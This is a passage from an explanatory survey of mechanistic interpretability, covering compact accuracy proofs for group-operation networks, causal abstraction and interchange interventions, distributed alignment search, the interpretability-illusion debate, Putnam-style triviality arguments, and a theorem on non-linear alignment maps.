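Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure the two earlier groups had missed. The matrices a network uses move a small set of points to one another's positions, as the matrices for three cards do with the corners of a triangle. A neuron's response to an input depends on how far along a fixed direction one of these points ends up.

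The triangle shows why both descriptions fit the individual neurons. If we turn it the right way and measure only how far left or right each corner lies, the corners have evenly spaced values, like the 1, 0 and −1 above. We can calculate a neuron's value from the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues would expect. The value also depends only on where one corner goes, so it is the same for every rearrangement in a coset.

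The earlier accounts didn't fully explain how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how the neurons could multiply matrices. The coset account didn't specify the values tightly enough. If the three places had the values 1, 0.99 and 0, subtraction would still give zero only for a match, but the neuron would barely distinguish the first two places. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the whole circuit, with one neuron, or several sharing the job, for each pair of points.

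This formula also explains why networks learn one representation of the permutations of five objects much more often than another, even though both use four-by-four matrices. The difference had puzzled researchers. The smallest set of points for the common representation has five members, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest set for the rarer one has ten, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons.

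A more recent result supports what the accounts have in common. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for any finite group, training leads each neuron to settle on a single irreducible representation. The proof covers idealised training on the complete multiplication table, in two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. Neurons in the networks in the dispute replace negative totals with zero, so the proof doesn't establish how they combine the two inputs.

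### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues asked how much each one helps to prove that a network is accurate. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. We can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, which for permutations of five objects means 14,400 pairs. If we understand how the network works, we should be able to prove a similar result with less computation. Wu and colleagues call this shorter proof compact.

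Their proof has four steps.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Work out how far the right answer's score is ahead of the next highest in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

Suppose the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network. If the real network's scores can reduce this lead by at most 3, the right answer must still win. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof doesn't guarantee that input, although the real network may still get it right. The share of guaranteed inputs is a lower bound on accuracy. A false explanation can't push this bound above the true accuracy, because step 3 always checks the real weights.

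The explanation by Wu and colleagues saves time because it treats all inputs symmetrically. The lead is the same for every pair, so step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network. They applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Explanation by Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
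| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported here |

The average of 50.4 per cent is misleading, because most networks had a bound close to either 100 per cent or zero. For 45 per cent of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. Wu and colleagues found that 45 of the 100 networks didn't fit their explanation. For instance, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and others measured the points along more than one direction. Among the 55 that did fit, the average bound was 91.7 per cent.

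The networks that didn't fit still had neurons that matched both representations and cosets. So even when both earlier descriptions are true of a network's neurons, they don't determine how the whole network works. The failed proofs led the researchers to differences they might otherwise have missed.

A high bound is strong evidence that an explanation captures what makes the network accurate. A bound of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because whoever turns the informal idea into a precise proof may assume a worse case than necessary. Wu and colleagues accept that this could have happened with cosets. Their result shows that the coset account, as they formalised it, leaves too much unexplained to guarantee any correct answers, but it doesn't refute the account.

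The proofs complement experiments that alter the network. Wu and colleagues took a network that the coset explanation couldn't fit and repeated the experiments that Stander and colleagues had run. The results went in the same direction, so the success of these experiments gives the coset explanation only limited support, although their failure could have counted against it.

Compact proofs don't guarantee a unique explanation either. Two explanations could both lead to good bounds, and we would then have to compare how tight the bounds are and how much computation each proof needs. One explanation could do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that the method is also hard to extend to larger networks, because small unexplained errors build up from step to step. Yip and colleagues did extend it to the MLP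 layer of pizza networks, using their integral to bound the error without evaluating every pair of numbers.

A proof of accuracy also takes its standard of correctness from outside the network, in this case from the group's multiplication table.

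## How can a proposed algorithm be tested against a network?

Researchers compared the rival accounts of addition and permutations using tests they designed for those problems. Causal abstraction provides a more general test for any algorithm with intermediate steps. We change the result of one step in the algorithm, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether the two give the same output.

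*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations where we think it stores the first sum with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If we are right, the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The answer would instead be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if that place held only the first number, or 15 if it held the total of all three.

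### The definitions

To make the test exact, researchers describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model M consists of a set of variables V and a set of rules F, one for each variable, which determine its value from the values of others:

M = (V, F).

In a network, the variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and the weights are part of the rules.

An intervention overrides the rule for a variable X and holds X at a fixed value x. We write the result on an input b as

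M[X ← x](b).

In an interchange intervention, the fixed value is the one that X takes on a second input. If b is the first input, called the base, and s is the second, called the source, the result is

M[X ← X(s)](b).

In a network, this is ordinary activation patching.

An alignment map connects a network L to an algorithm H. For each variable X in the algorithm, it picks out a group of the network's variables, Π(X), and gives a rule π for reading the value of X from them:

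π: values of Π(X) → value of X.

The groups can't overlap, and the map may leave out some activations. Together, the rules form one function, τ, which translates a state of the whole network into a state of the algorithm.

The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm. For every intervention i that the map covers,

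τ(L after i) = H after ω(i),

where ω(i) is the matching intervention. Without the requirement of separate groups, this equation defines a looser relation called exact transformation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as perhaps the weakest notion of abstraction in the literature.

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the score that Méloux and colleagues used for their XOR formulas. Over N tested swaps,

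IIA = (1/N) × Σ [output of L after the swap = output of H after the matching swap],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, points out that if the base and source are always the same input, IIA is just the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. The other swaps are what make it a test of the steps as well as the function.

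### Three gates in a small network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* applies these definitions to hierarchical equality, the puzzle of judging whether two pairs are alike in that both match or neither does. The proposed algorithm uses three XNOR gates, each of which returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise:

B₁ = XNOR(a₁, a₂), B₂ = XNOR(a₃, a₄), C = XNOR(B₁, B₂).

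The paper gives a network with weights chosen by hand. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

If the inputs are 0s and 1s, h₁ + h₂ is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't. Call this sum d, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair e. The second hidden layer computes max(0, d − e), max(0, e − d), d and e. The output is

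y = max(0, |d − e| − 0.99d − 0.99e).

The network's answer is 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is positive.

The last two weights must be negative. On the input (0, 1, 0, 1), neither pair matches, so the answer should be 1. With weights of +0.99, y would be 1.98 and the network would answer 0. With weights of −0.99, the total is −1.98, which the final step turns into y = 0, so the network answers 1. The longer version of the example in *Causal Abstraction* also has negative weights here, written −(1 − ε) for a small ε. The weights can't be exactly −1, because y would be 0 for every input and the network would always answer 1.

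The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which is 1 if the two activations are equal. It assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way, and y to C. It does not use the second hidden layer. The table shows a run on a base input, a run on a source input, and the base run repeated with the values of h₃ and h₄ from the source run.

| | Base | Source | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
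| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B₁, B₂ in the algorithm | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both original runs output 0, but the swap produces a 1, as the algorithm predicts. So the swap didn't just carry over the source's answer. There are 16 inputs, so we can test each of the first two gates with 256 combinations of base and source. The network's later layers depend only on d and e, so it passes every test and its IIA is 1.

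This perfect score covers only activations that some input produces. On every input, at least one of h₁ and h₂ is 0. If we force both to 3 and leave h₃ and h₄ at 0, the two members of each group are equal, so under the rule for reading them, both pairs match and the algorithm answers 1. But d is now 6, which makes y 0.06, and the network answers 0. *Causal Abstraction* deals with such cases by leaving the map undefined for states that no input produces.

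### Learning a rotation

In the handmade network, each gate has its own neurons. Trained networks often spread one value over many neurons and use each neuron for several values. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can hide an algorithm. Their example is a network that decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its hidden neurons are

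h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. We might guess that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q. To test this, take p = 0 and q = 1 as the base, with both inputs equal to 1 as the source. Swapping in p should change the answer to yes. The source's h₁ is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the network still answers no and the test fails.

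The two neurons do hold p and q, but the weights rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, the first coordinate is exactly p and the second is exactly q. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate the result by 20 degrees again, we get h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the network outputs yes. The first test failed because of the choice of coordinates.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. The network and the algorithm stay fixed, and only the rotation R changes.

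1. Choose a layer and decide how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable in the algorithm.
2. Pick a base and a source, and work out the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. Rotate the network's activations for both inputs, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust R to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with other inputs.

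In symbols, the new activations are

R⁻¹(unswapped part of R·h(b) + swapped part of R·h(s)).

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends DAS to also learn how many coordinates each variable needs.

Geiger and colleagues trained small networks on hierarchical equality, using random lists of numbers as the items, until the networks also answered perfectly on new items. The researchers then tested three proposals about the intermediate values. Guessing would give an IIA of about 0.5.

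| Proposed intermediate values | Best IIA with a learned rotation | Best IIA without rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which item comes first | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The first result is good evidence that the network computes both comparisons, and no grouping of neurons that the researchers tried revealed this. But they measured these scores on the same swaps they used to train the rotation, and reported the best of three attempts. Anything that computes both comparisons also computes the left one, so the score of 0.99 for the left pair doesn't support a rival algorithm. This proposal is the three-gate algorithm with one gate left out of the description.

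A flexible search might find structure in any network. To test this, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance. IIA didn't improve in small networks, but it did rise when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the 16-number input. They took these results as a sign that DAS can't build new behaviour from random structure. That is reassuring for their trained networks, whose layers had 16 or 32 neurons, but much less so for very wide layers.

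Even a perfect score can be misleading about what a network stores. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a Google language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The model judged whether the first sentence implies the second. DAS found coordinates with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word implies the other. But a second search split these coordinates into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The model had apparently stored the two words, and swapping both together has the same effect as swapping the relation between them. In the hierarchical equality networks, the same check failed to extract the first item from the left comparison, so those networks seem to store the comparison itself.

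### Two algorithms that translate into each other

A rotation is one way to redescribe a system using different variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* calls any reversible redescription a translation. It proposes that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system. The paper then shows how permissive this definition can be.

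Consider a second model for hierarchical equality, which has no variable for whether the right pair matches. It computes whether the left pair matches, D₁, and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, D₂. Its output copies D₂. We can translate it into the three-gate model with

B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂).

This works because we can deduce the missing comparison. If the left pair matches and the answer is yes, the right pair must match too. For the input (0, 1, 0, 0), D₁ and D₂ are both 0, so B₂ is 1 and the right pair matches. Conversely, we can compute D₂ as XNOR(B₁, B₂), so no information is lost in either direction.

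Interventions on one model can also be translated into interventions on the other, but the translated versions aren't always simple. If we set B₁ to 0 in the three-gate model, the answer depends only on the right pair, and is yes if that pair doesn't match. Setting D₁ to 0 in the second model has no effect on the answer, because nothing depends on D₁. To get the same result as in the three-gate model, we also have to replace the rule for D₂ with one that returns 1 when a₃ and a₄ differ.

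The second model therefore implements the three-gate algorithm by the paper's definition, as long as we allow this translation. This is a problem for the idea of one true algorithm, because most people would say the two models solve the puzzle differently. One compares both pairs and then compares the results, while the other has no separate step for the right pair. Each is a complete and causally accurate redescription of the other, so the equation for exact transformation can't be used to choose between them.

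The paper accepts this result. If we only want to control a system and predict the effect of each intervention, the translation does everything the three-gate model is meant to do. According to the paper, we are reluctant to call this the same algorithm because of our standards for a good explanation, especially one that should predict behaviour on new inputs.

One could instead allow only simple interventions. Overwriting B₁ reverses the answer in the three-gate model, but overwriting D₁ has no effect in the second model, so an experimenter who knows the variables can tell the models apart. In a neural network, however, the experimenter doesn't know the variables in advance, and intervening only on single neurons would have missed the algorithm in the 20-degree example. Allowing rotations but nothing more complicated would handle both cases, because no weighted sum of the second model's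 variables shows whether the right pair matches.

Some evidence supports drawing the line there. According to the paper, no causal variable found so far in a large pretrained language model requires a more complicated map. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols in a way that requires one, so the line could exclude real mechanisms. A theorem about unrestricted maps shows that removing the line altogether makes the test nearly uninformative.

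### Can a patch work through an inactive pathway?

Researchers disagree about what a successful swap shows, even when they use only rotations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can produce the predicted output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

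y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The output seems to come from the third neuron. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, patching h₃ changes the hidden values to (1, 0, 5) and the output to 5, as expected. But we can also patch along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and not at all in h₂, so this patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again the expected 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but only because the patch makes h₂ nonzero, which never happens in an ordinary run.

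Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. They used DAS to find two directions for the position signal that passes from the S-inhibition heads to the name mover heads, one in the residual stream and one in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between these heads but contributes very little to the task. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's average preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

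| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without the part that later readers ignore | Everything at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole layer's activity has none of the predicted effect. In the residual stream, the learned direction passes both checks. It also closely resembles the direction the name mover heads are most sensitive to, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. DAS can therefore find a direction that the model really uses, but the fact that a direction changes the output isn't enough to show that the model uses it.

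Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the first of these checks would also reject good explanations. They apply it to h₃, which Makelov and colleagues consider the right answer in the copying network. In the coordinates (h₁, h₂, h₃), the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When they patch along only the second part, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 20 per cent of the effect remains.

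This counterexample depends on using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the length-1 directions that Makelov and colleagues patch along. Rescaling it to length 1 reduces the loss, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss even larger. After rescaling, the patch changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, which is the full effect. The supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled check, because its effective part lies along the same line. The check can't tell the two directions apart in a network this simple, so the counterexample doesn't show that the check rejects good explanations.

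Their more general point, which doesn't depend on the scaling, is that a direction carrying a real signal can also include variation that later parts of the network ignore. Activations normally vary in this way, so such variation alone isn't a sign of illusion. They add that the copying network computes something like x − x + x, and that there are two ways to describe this as copying x.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch in the MLP made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time. By their standards, an IIA that low means that the search failed to find the variable. This is a fair defence of IIA, since nobody relying on it would have accepted the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that several components share the position signal, so changing one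 of them often won't change the answer. In their second experiment, on GPT-2 XL, patches did change the answer, for example from Paris to Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Those effects disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore.

Makelov and colleagues prove that a patch can give the predicted output without showing how the value normally travels through the chosen neurons. They don't prove that the MLP in layer 8 plays no part. They acknowledge that it might contain two signals about position that normally cancel, in which case patching one of them would reveal something real. They also show that, with a different choice of axes for the copying network, the "illusory" direction is the one that carries x and the other two axes are inactive. Calling h₃ the true pathway therefore assumes that individual neurons are the right units.

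For GPT-2, a similar change of axes would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components. Makelov and colleagues argue that this would make the explanation more complicated, because attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work. Their best evidence against cancelling signals comes from replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. DAS still found a direction in the randomized MLP, and it affected the model's answers even more strongly, so finding one in the original MLP is very little evidence that training had put a position signal there.

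## Does every network implement every algorithm?

A search limited to rotations can find a usable direction even in an MLP with random weights. If we allow alignment maps of any complexity, a network that gets the right answers will match every algorithm that gives those answers. Philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

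Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle argued that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs the word processor WordStar. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir (2012) describes a version from the 1970s, which philosophers credit to Ian Hinckfuss, in which a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organisation of a person. Shagrir points out that such results would threaten to make computational theories of the mind trivial. If a wall runs every program, saying that the brain runs a particular one explains nothing about the mind.

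### Putnam's rock

These arguments rely on a loose notion of implementation. We pair the physical states of an object with the states of a program. The object implements the program if, whenever the program moves from one state to another, the object moves between the corresponding physical states. *Computation in Context* (2024) notes that this account is attractive at first sight, partly because it fits many kinds of computational model.

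Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, works through Putnam's construction for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a program that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in the same total state twice, and we can give its state in each minute a separate name.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
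|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Program | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We define physical state a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and physical state b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". For these seven minutes, the rock alternates between a and b as the program alternates between A and B. We only have to group the seven states differently to get a different program.

Chalmers objects that to implement a program, a system must also be able to behave correctly in situations that never arise. A gust of wind at 12:03 could have put the rock into a state that belongs to neither group. If the program also has a rule that C leads to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to it, because this run never reached C. The rock matches the record of one run, much as a videotape of someone's life shows the events in order but can't respond to anything new.

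Chalmers himself shows that this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the object contains a clock, which steps through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. If we assign a different dial setting to each state a program might start from, the object implements every program that takes no input. For programs with inputs, we need a memory that enters a different state for each possible sequence of inputs. We pair each memory state with the state the program would reach after those inputs. An object with such a memory and a dial implements every program whose outputs match its own.

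Suppose a machine outputs 0 for every number it receives. A second machine works out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If we attach a dial and a record of past inputs to the first machine, it implements the second, although it performs no test on the numbers it receives.

Chalmers concludes that a useful definition of implementation has to refer to the object's parts. He describes a program's state as a list of components, requires each component to correspond to a separate region of the object, and requires the right transitions for every combination of component states. To meet these requirements through tricks with memory, an object with three components would need each region to record what all three held a moment before. The object would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. No real object could do this, though Chalmers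 concedes that his definition still admits such systems in principle. He also warns that dividing the state into components is useless if an arbitrary rule can read each component from the whole object instead of from a separate region.

*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen philosophers who have answered Putnam and Searle by adding constraints. Some doubts remain. Shagrir argues that the stricter theories still let one physical system implement several complex automata at once, and Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened under other conditions. Part of that dispute is about consciousness: it seems odd that cutting a connection the brain isn't using could change what someone is experiencing. This worry has less force for neural networks, because there we want to know what would happen if we changed an input or an activation.

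### A theorem about networks

Causal abstraction meets Chalmers's first demand, because every swap of internal values tests what would have happened if those values had been different. It is less strict about separate parts, because an alignment map may mix all the activations in a layer, as a rotation does, before dividing the result among the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mixing can take any reversible form, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, provided the pair meets five assumptions (Theorem 1). The theorem covers swaps that use values produced by an input or an earlier swap.

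1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one. This is true of strings of text and of digital images.
2. Different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer. The researchers prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two that coincided.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it. This can fail in language models, some of which can never rank certain tokens first.
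4. The network is large enough. Each variable in the algorithm gets a neuron, in the right order, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network already performs the task correctly.

The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms for the task the network performs. For example, a network that adds implements every addition algorithm that fits inside it, but not subtraction.

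The three-gate algorithm for hierarchical equality illustrates why the theorem is true. It outputs yes if B₁ (whether the left pair matches) equals B₂ (whether the right pair matches). If every item is 0 or 1, there are 16 inputs. To describe the map, we number the inputs by reading their items as binary digits, so (0, 1, 0, 0) is 4 and (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13.

1. It relabels the activations so that every new coordinate holds the number of the input. For input 4, the coordinate for B₁, the coordinate for B₂ and a spare one all hold 4.
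2. To find the value of B₁, we look up input 4 and see that its left pair doesn't match.
3. We swap in B₂ from input 13. The coordinates are now (4, 13, 4), a combination that no input produces.
4. We work out what the algorithm should answer. The left pair of input 4 doesn't match, and neither does the right pair of input 13, so the answer is yes.
5. We haven't yet decided which activations (4, 13, 4) stands for. We choose an unused setting that makes the rest of the network answer yes.

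The second assumption makes the first step possible, and the third guarantees that a suitable setting exists for the last step. Very small changes to that setting don't alter the answer, so there are infinitely many suitable settings, and we can keep the map reversible by giving every combination its own. If we swap in a value from the same input, the coordinates don't change and the network gives its ordinary answer. The fifth assumption is needed because that answer must already be right.

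In this construction, we run the algorithm ourselves in step 4 and store the result in the map. The network only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to give each answer. The second assumption plays the role of Chalmers's input memory, and the map reads each variable from the whole layer, which he warned against. The network doesn't have to triple in size because a single real number has unlimited digits and can record an entire input. Real computers store only finitely many digits. A 16-bit coordinate has 65,536 possible values, far too few for every input to a language model to have its own value. The theorem therefore describes idealised networks, although on a real one we could spread the record over many coordinates.

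### What the maps did in practice

A proof that a map exists doesn't show whether anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map and measured their IIA on new examples. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they are and searched for the best group of neurons for each variable. The linear map is essentially the learned rotation that DAS uses. The non-linear map is a neural network in which every step can be undone, and they could make it more powerful by adding or widening layers.

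They first repeated the experiment on hierarchical equality, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, IIA for the two comparison algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original study by Geiger and colleagues. That drop would normally be evidence about where the network stores the comparisons. With a ten-layer non-linear map, however, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent. IIA with simpler maps gradually improved during training.

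They then tested an algorithm for identifying indirect objects on four Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The algorithm has a single intermediate value, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name if the order is ABAB and the first name if it is ABBA.

| Pythia models | Can they do the task? | IIA with a non-linear map |
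|---|---|---|
| All four sizes, untrained | No | Near-perfect |
| 31 and 70 million weights, trained | No | Lower, though the researchers still count it as a success |
| 160 and 410 million weights, trained | Yes | Near-perfect |

The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training began. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps of one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. The researchers also tested five versions of this model trained from different random starts. One never learned the task, and even complex maps fit another poorly. They suspect that they hadn't trained the map well enough in the second case.

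A model that can't do a task can still get a high IIA for an algorithm that can, because of how people measure IIA. Each test overwrites part of the model's internal state, so a powerful map can write in a state that leads to the right answer. If many of the tests swapped an input with itself, the map would put back exactly what it took out, the model would make its usual mistakes, and IIA would fall. Sutter and colleagues accept that an algorithm for a task can't be a true abstraction of a network that fails the task. The untrained models therefore don't implement the algorithm even on the permissive definition, and anyone who reported their ordinary accuracy next to the IIA would notice. Reporting accuracy doesn't help when a trained network gets everything right and we want to know how.

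### Does the map do the computing?

The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew, because they had trained the networks to follow it. The input is three pairs of items. Let p, q and r be 1 if the first, middle and last pair match, and 0 if they don't. The answer is yes if the middle pair and at least one other pair match, which we can compute in two ways:

(p AND q) OR (q AND r), or q AND (p OR r).

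The first algorithm has the intermediate values `p AND q` and `q AND r`. The second has `q` and `p OR r`. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the first algorithm's values in their second layer and others to hold the second algorithm's values there, then tested both algorithms on each network.

| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map, same algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Non-linear map, other algorithm |
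|---|---|---|---|
| (p AND q) OR (q AND r) | Perfect | About 0.75 | Nearly perfect |
| q AND (p OR r) | Perfect | About 0.65 | Perfect |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm, but the non-linear maps did not distinguish between the two. We can work out by hand that the non-linear map must be adding something in the first row. Take a base input in which only the first pair matches and a source in which only the middle pair matches. If we replace the base's q with the source's, the second algorithm should answer yes, since q is now 1 and p OR r is still 1. If the base has no matching pairs, the same swap should give no. But p AND q and q AND r are both 0 in all three of these inputs, so those two values are not enough to get both answers right. The map must compute p OR r from other traces of the input in the activations, then set a state that produces the required answer.

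Results from untrained networks support the same conclusion. A network with random weights hasn't learned to compare items, so when a swap of comparisons succeeds, the map almost certainly did the comparing. The ten-layer map in the main experiments was deeper than the network it was meant to interpret. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, makes a related objection to the philosophical arguments, that they fail on grounds of computational complexity. Mapping a program onto Putnam's rock, for example, saves us no work in predicting what the program will do next, because we have to run the program ourselves to label the rock's states.

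Even a powerful map can fail in practice. For one hierarchical equality algorithm, IIA stayed near 0.5, the level of guessing, with all three kinds of map. This algorithm stores the first item itself and makes all the comparisons afterwards. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of the maps they used. When they trained a map on the full set of 1,280,000 examples, IIA never rose above 0.55 even on those examples, but with only 1,000 examples it passed 0.99 on them, which shows that the map could memorise a small set.

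The activations suggest why this algorithm was so hard. In the third layer, the closest activations from inputs with the same two comparisons were about 45 times closer together than the closest from inputs with different comparisons. In the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two. The trained network had nearly erased differences between items that no longer mattered to its answer, and this algorithm depends on those differences. Reversible networks failed to learn a map for this algorithm but learned maps for the others, so *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* goes too far when it says that they couldn't learn the maps the theorem promises. A map of limited power can therefore still reveal something about a network, even if the limit is generous.

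### What does success on new examples show?

The map in the proof is a huge lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting. The maps they trained, however, worked on held-out examples. For hierarchical equality, these were new random numbers, so memorising old ones would not have helped. Success on new examples of the same kind rules out a lookup table, but not a map that has learned to do the task itself.

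In the main experiment on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they found no map, however complex, that worked for the untrained 410-million-weight model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned to extract particular names from it. The trained model already had a general way of handling names, which the map could use.

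This is good evidence that the trained and untrained models differ in a way the usual score missed. It is weaker evidence about which algorithm the trained model uses, because the researchers tested only one. In principle, a map could also learn a general procedure that works for new names. A good way to check would be to take the networks with a known algorithm and test whether the wrong algorithm still fits on new kinds of input.

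Interpretability researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are small models trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss information that the network has, while a complex one may learn the property itself. Researchers proposed checking how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or preferring probes with short descriptions. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of this settled the argument. Interventions have the same problem, although many people hoped they would avoid it because they test what the network uses and not just what it contains. An alignment map writes to the network as well as reading from it, so a complex map has more opportunity than a probe to perform the computation itself.

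### Is the limit to linear maps a discovery?

Allowing only linear maps rules out the theorem's construction, but this limit needs a justification beyond avoiding the result. One justification is that a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read a value that lies along a direction in a single step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that neuroscientists often use linear maps for a similar reason: if a weighted sum recovers some information, other parts of the brain can probably use it easily. But a network has many layers, so it could also store a value in a more complicated form and unpack it over several steps.

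The small recurrent networks that repeat sequences, mentioned earlier as an exception, do this. They store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as the size of the signal along that direction. When a symbol occurs twice, its two signals differ in size but lie along the same line, so no rotation separates them. Circles and dials take up two or more dimensions, but a linear map can still pick out the whole circle and swap it, so they are not exceptions of this kind.

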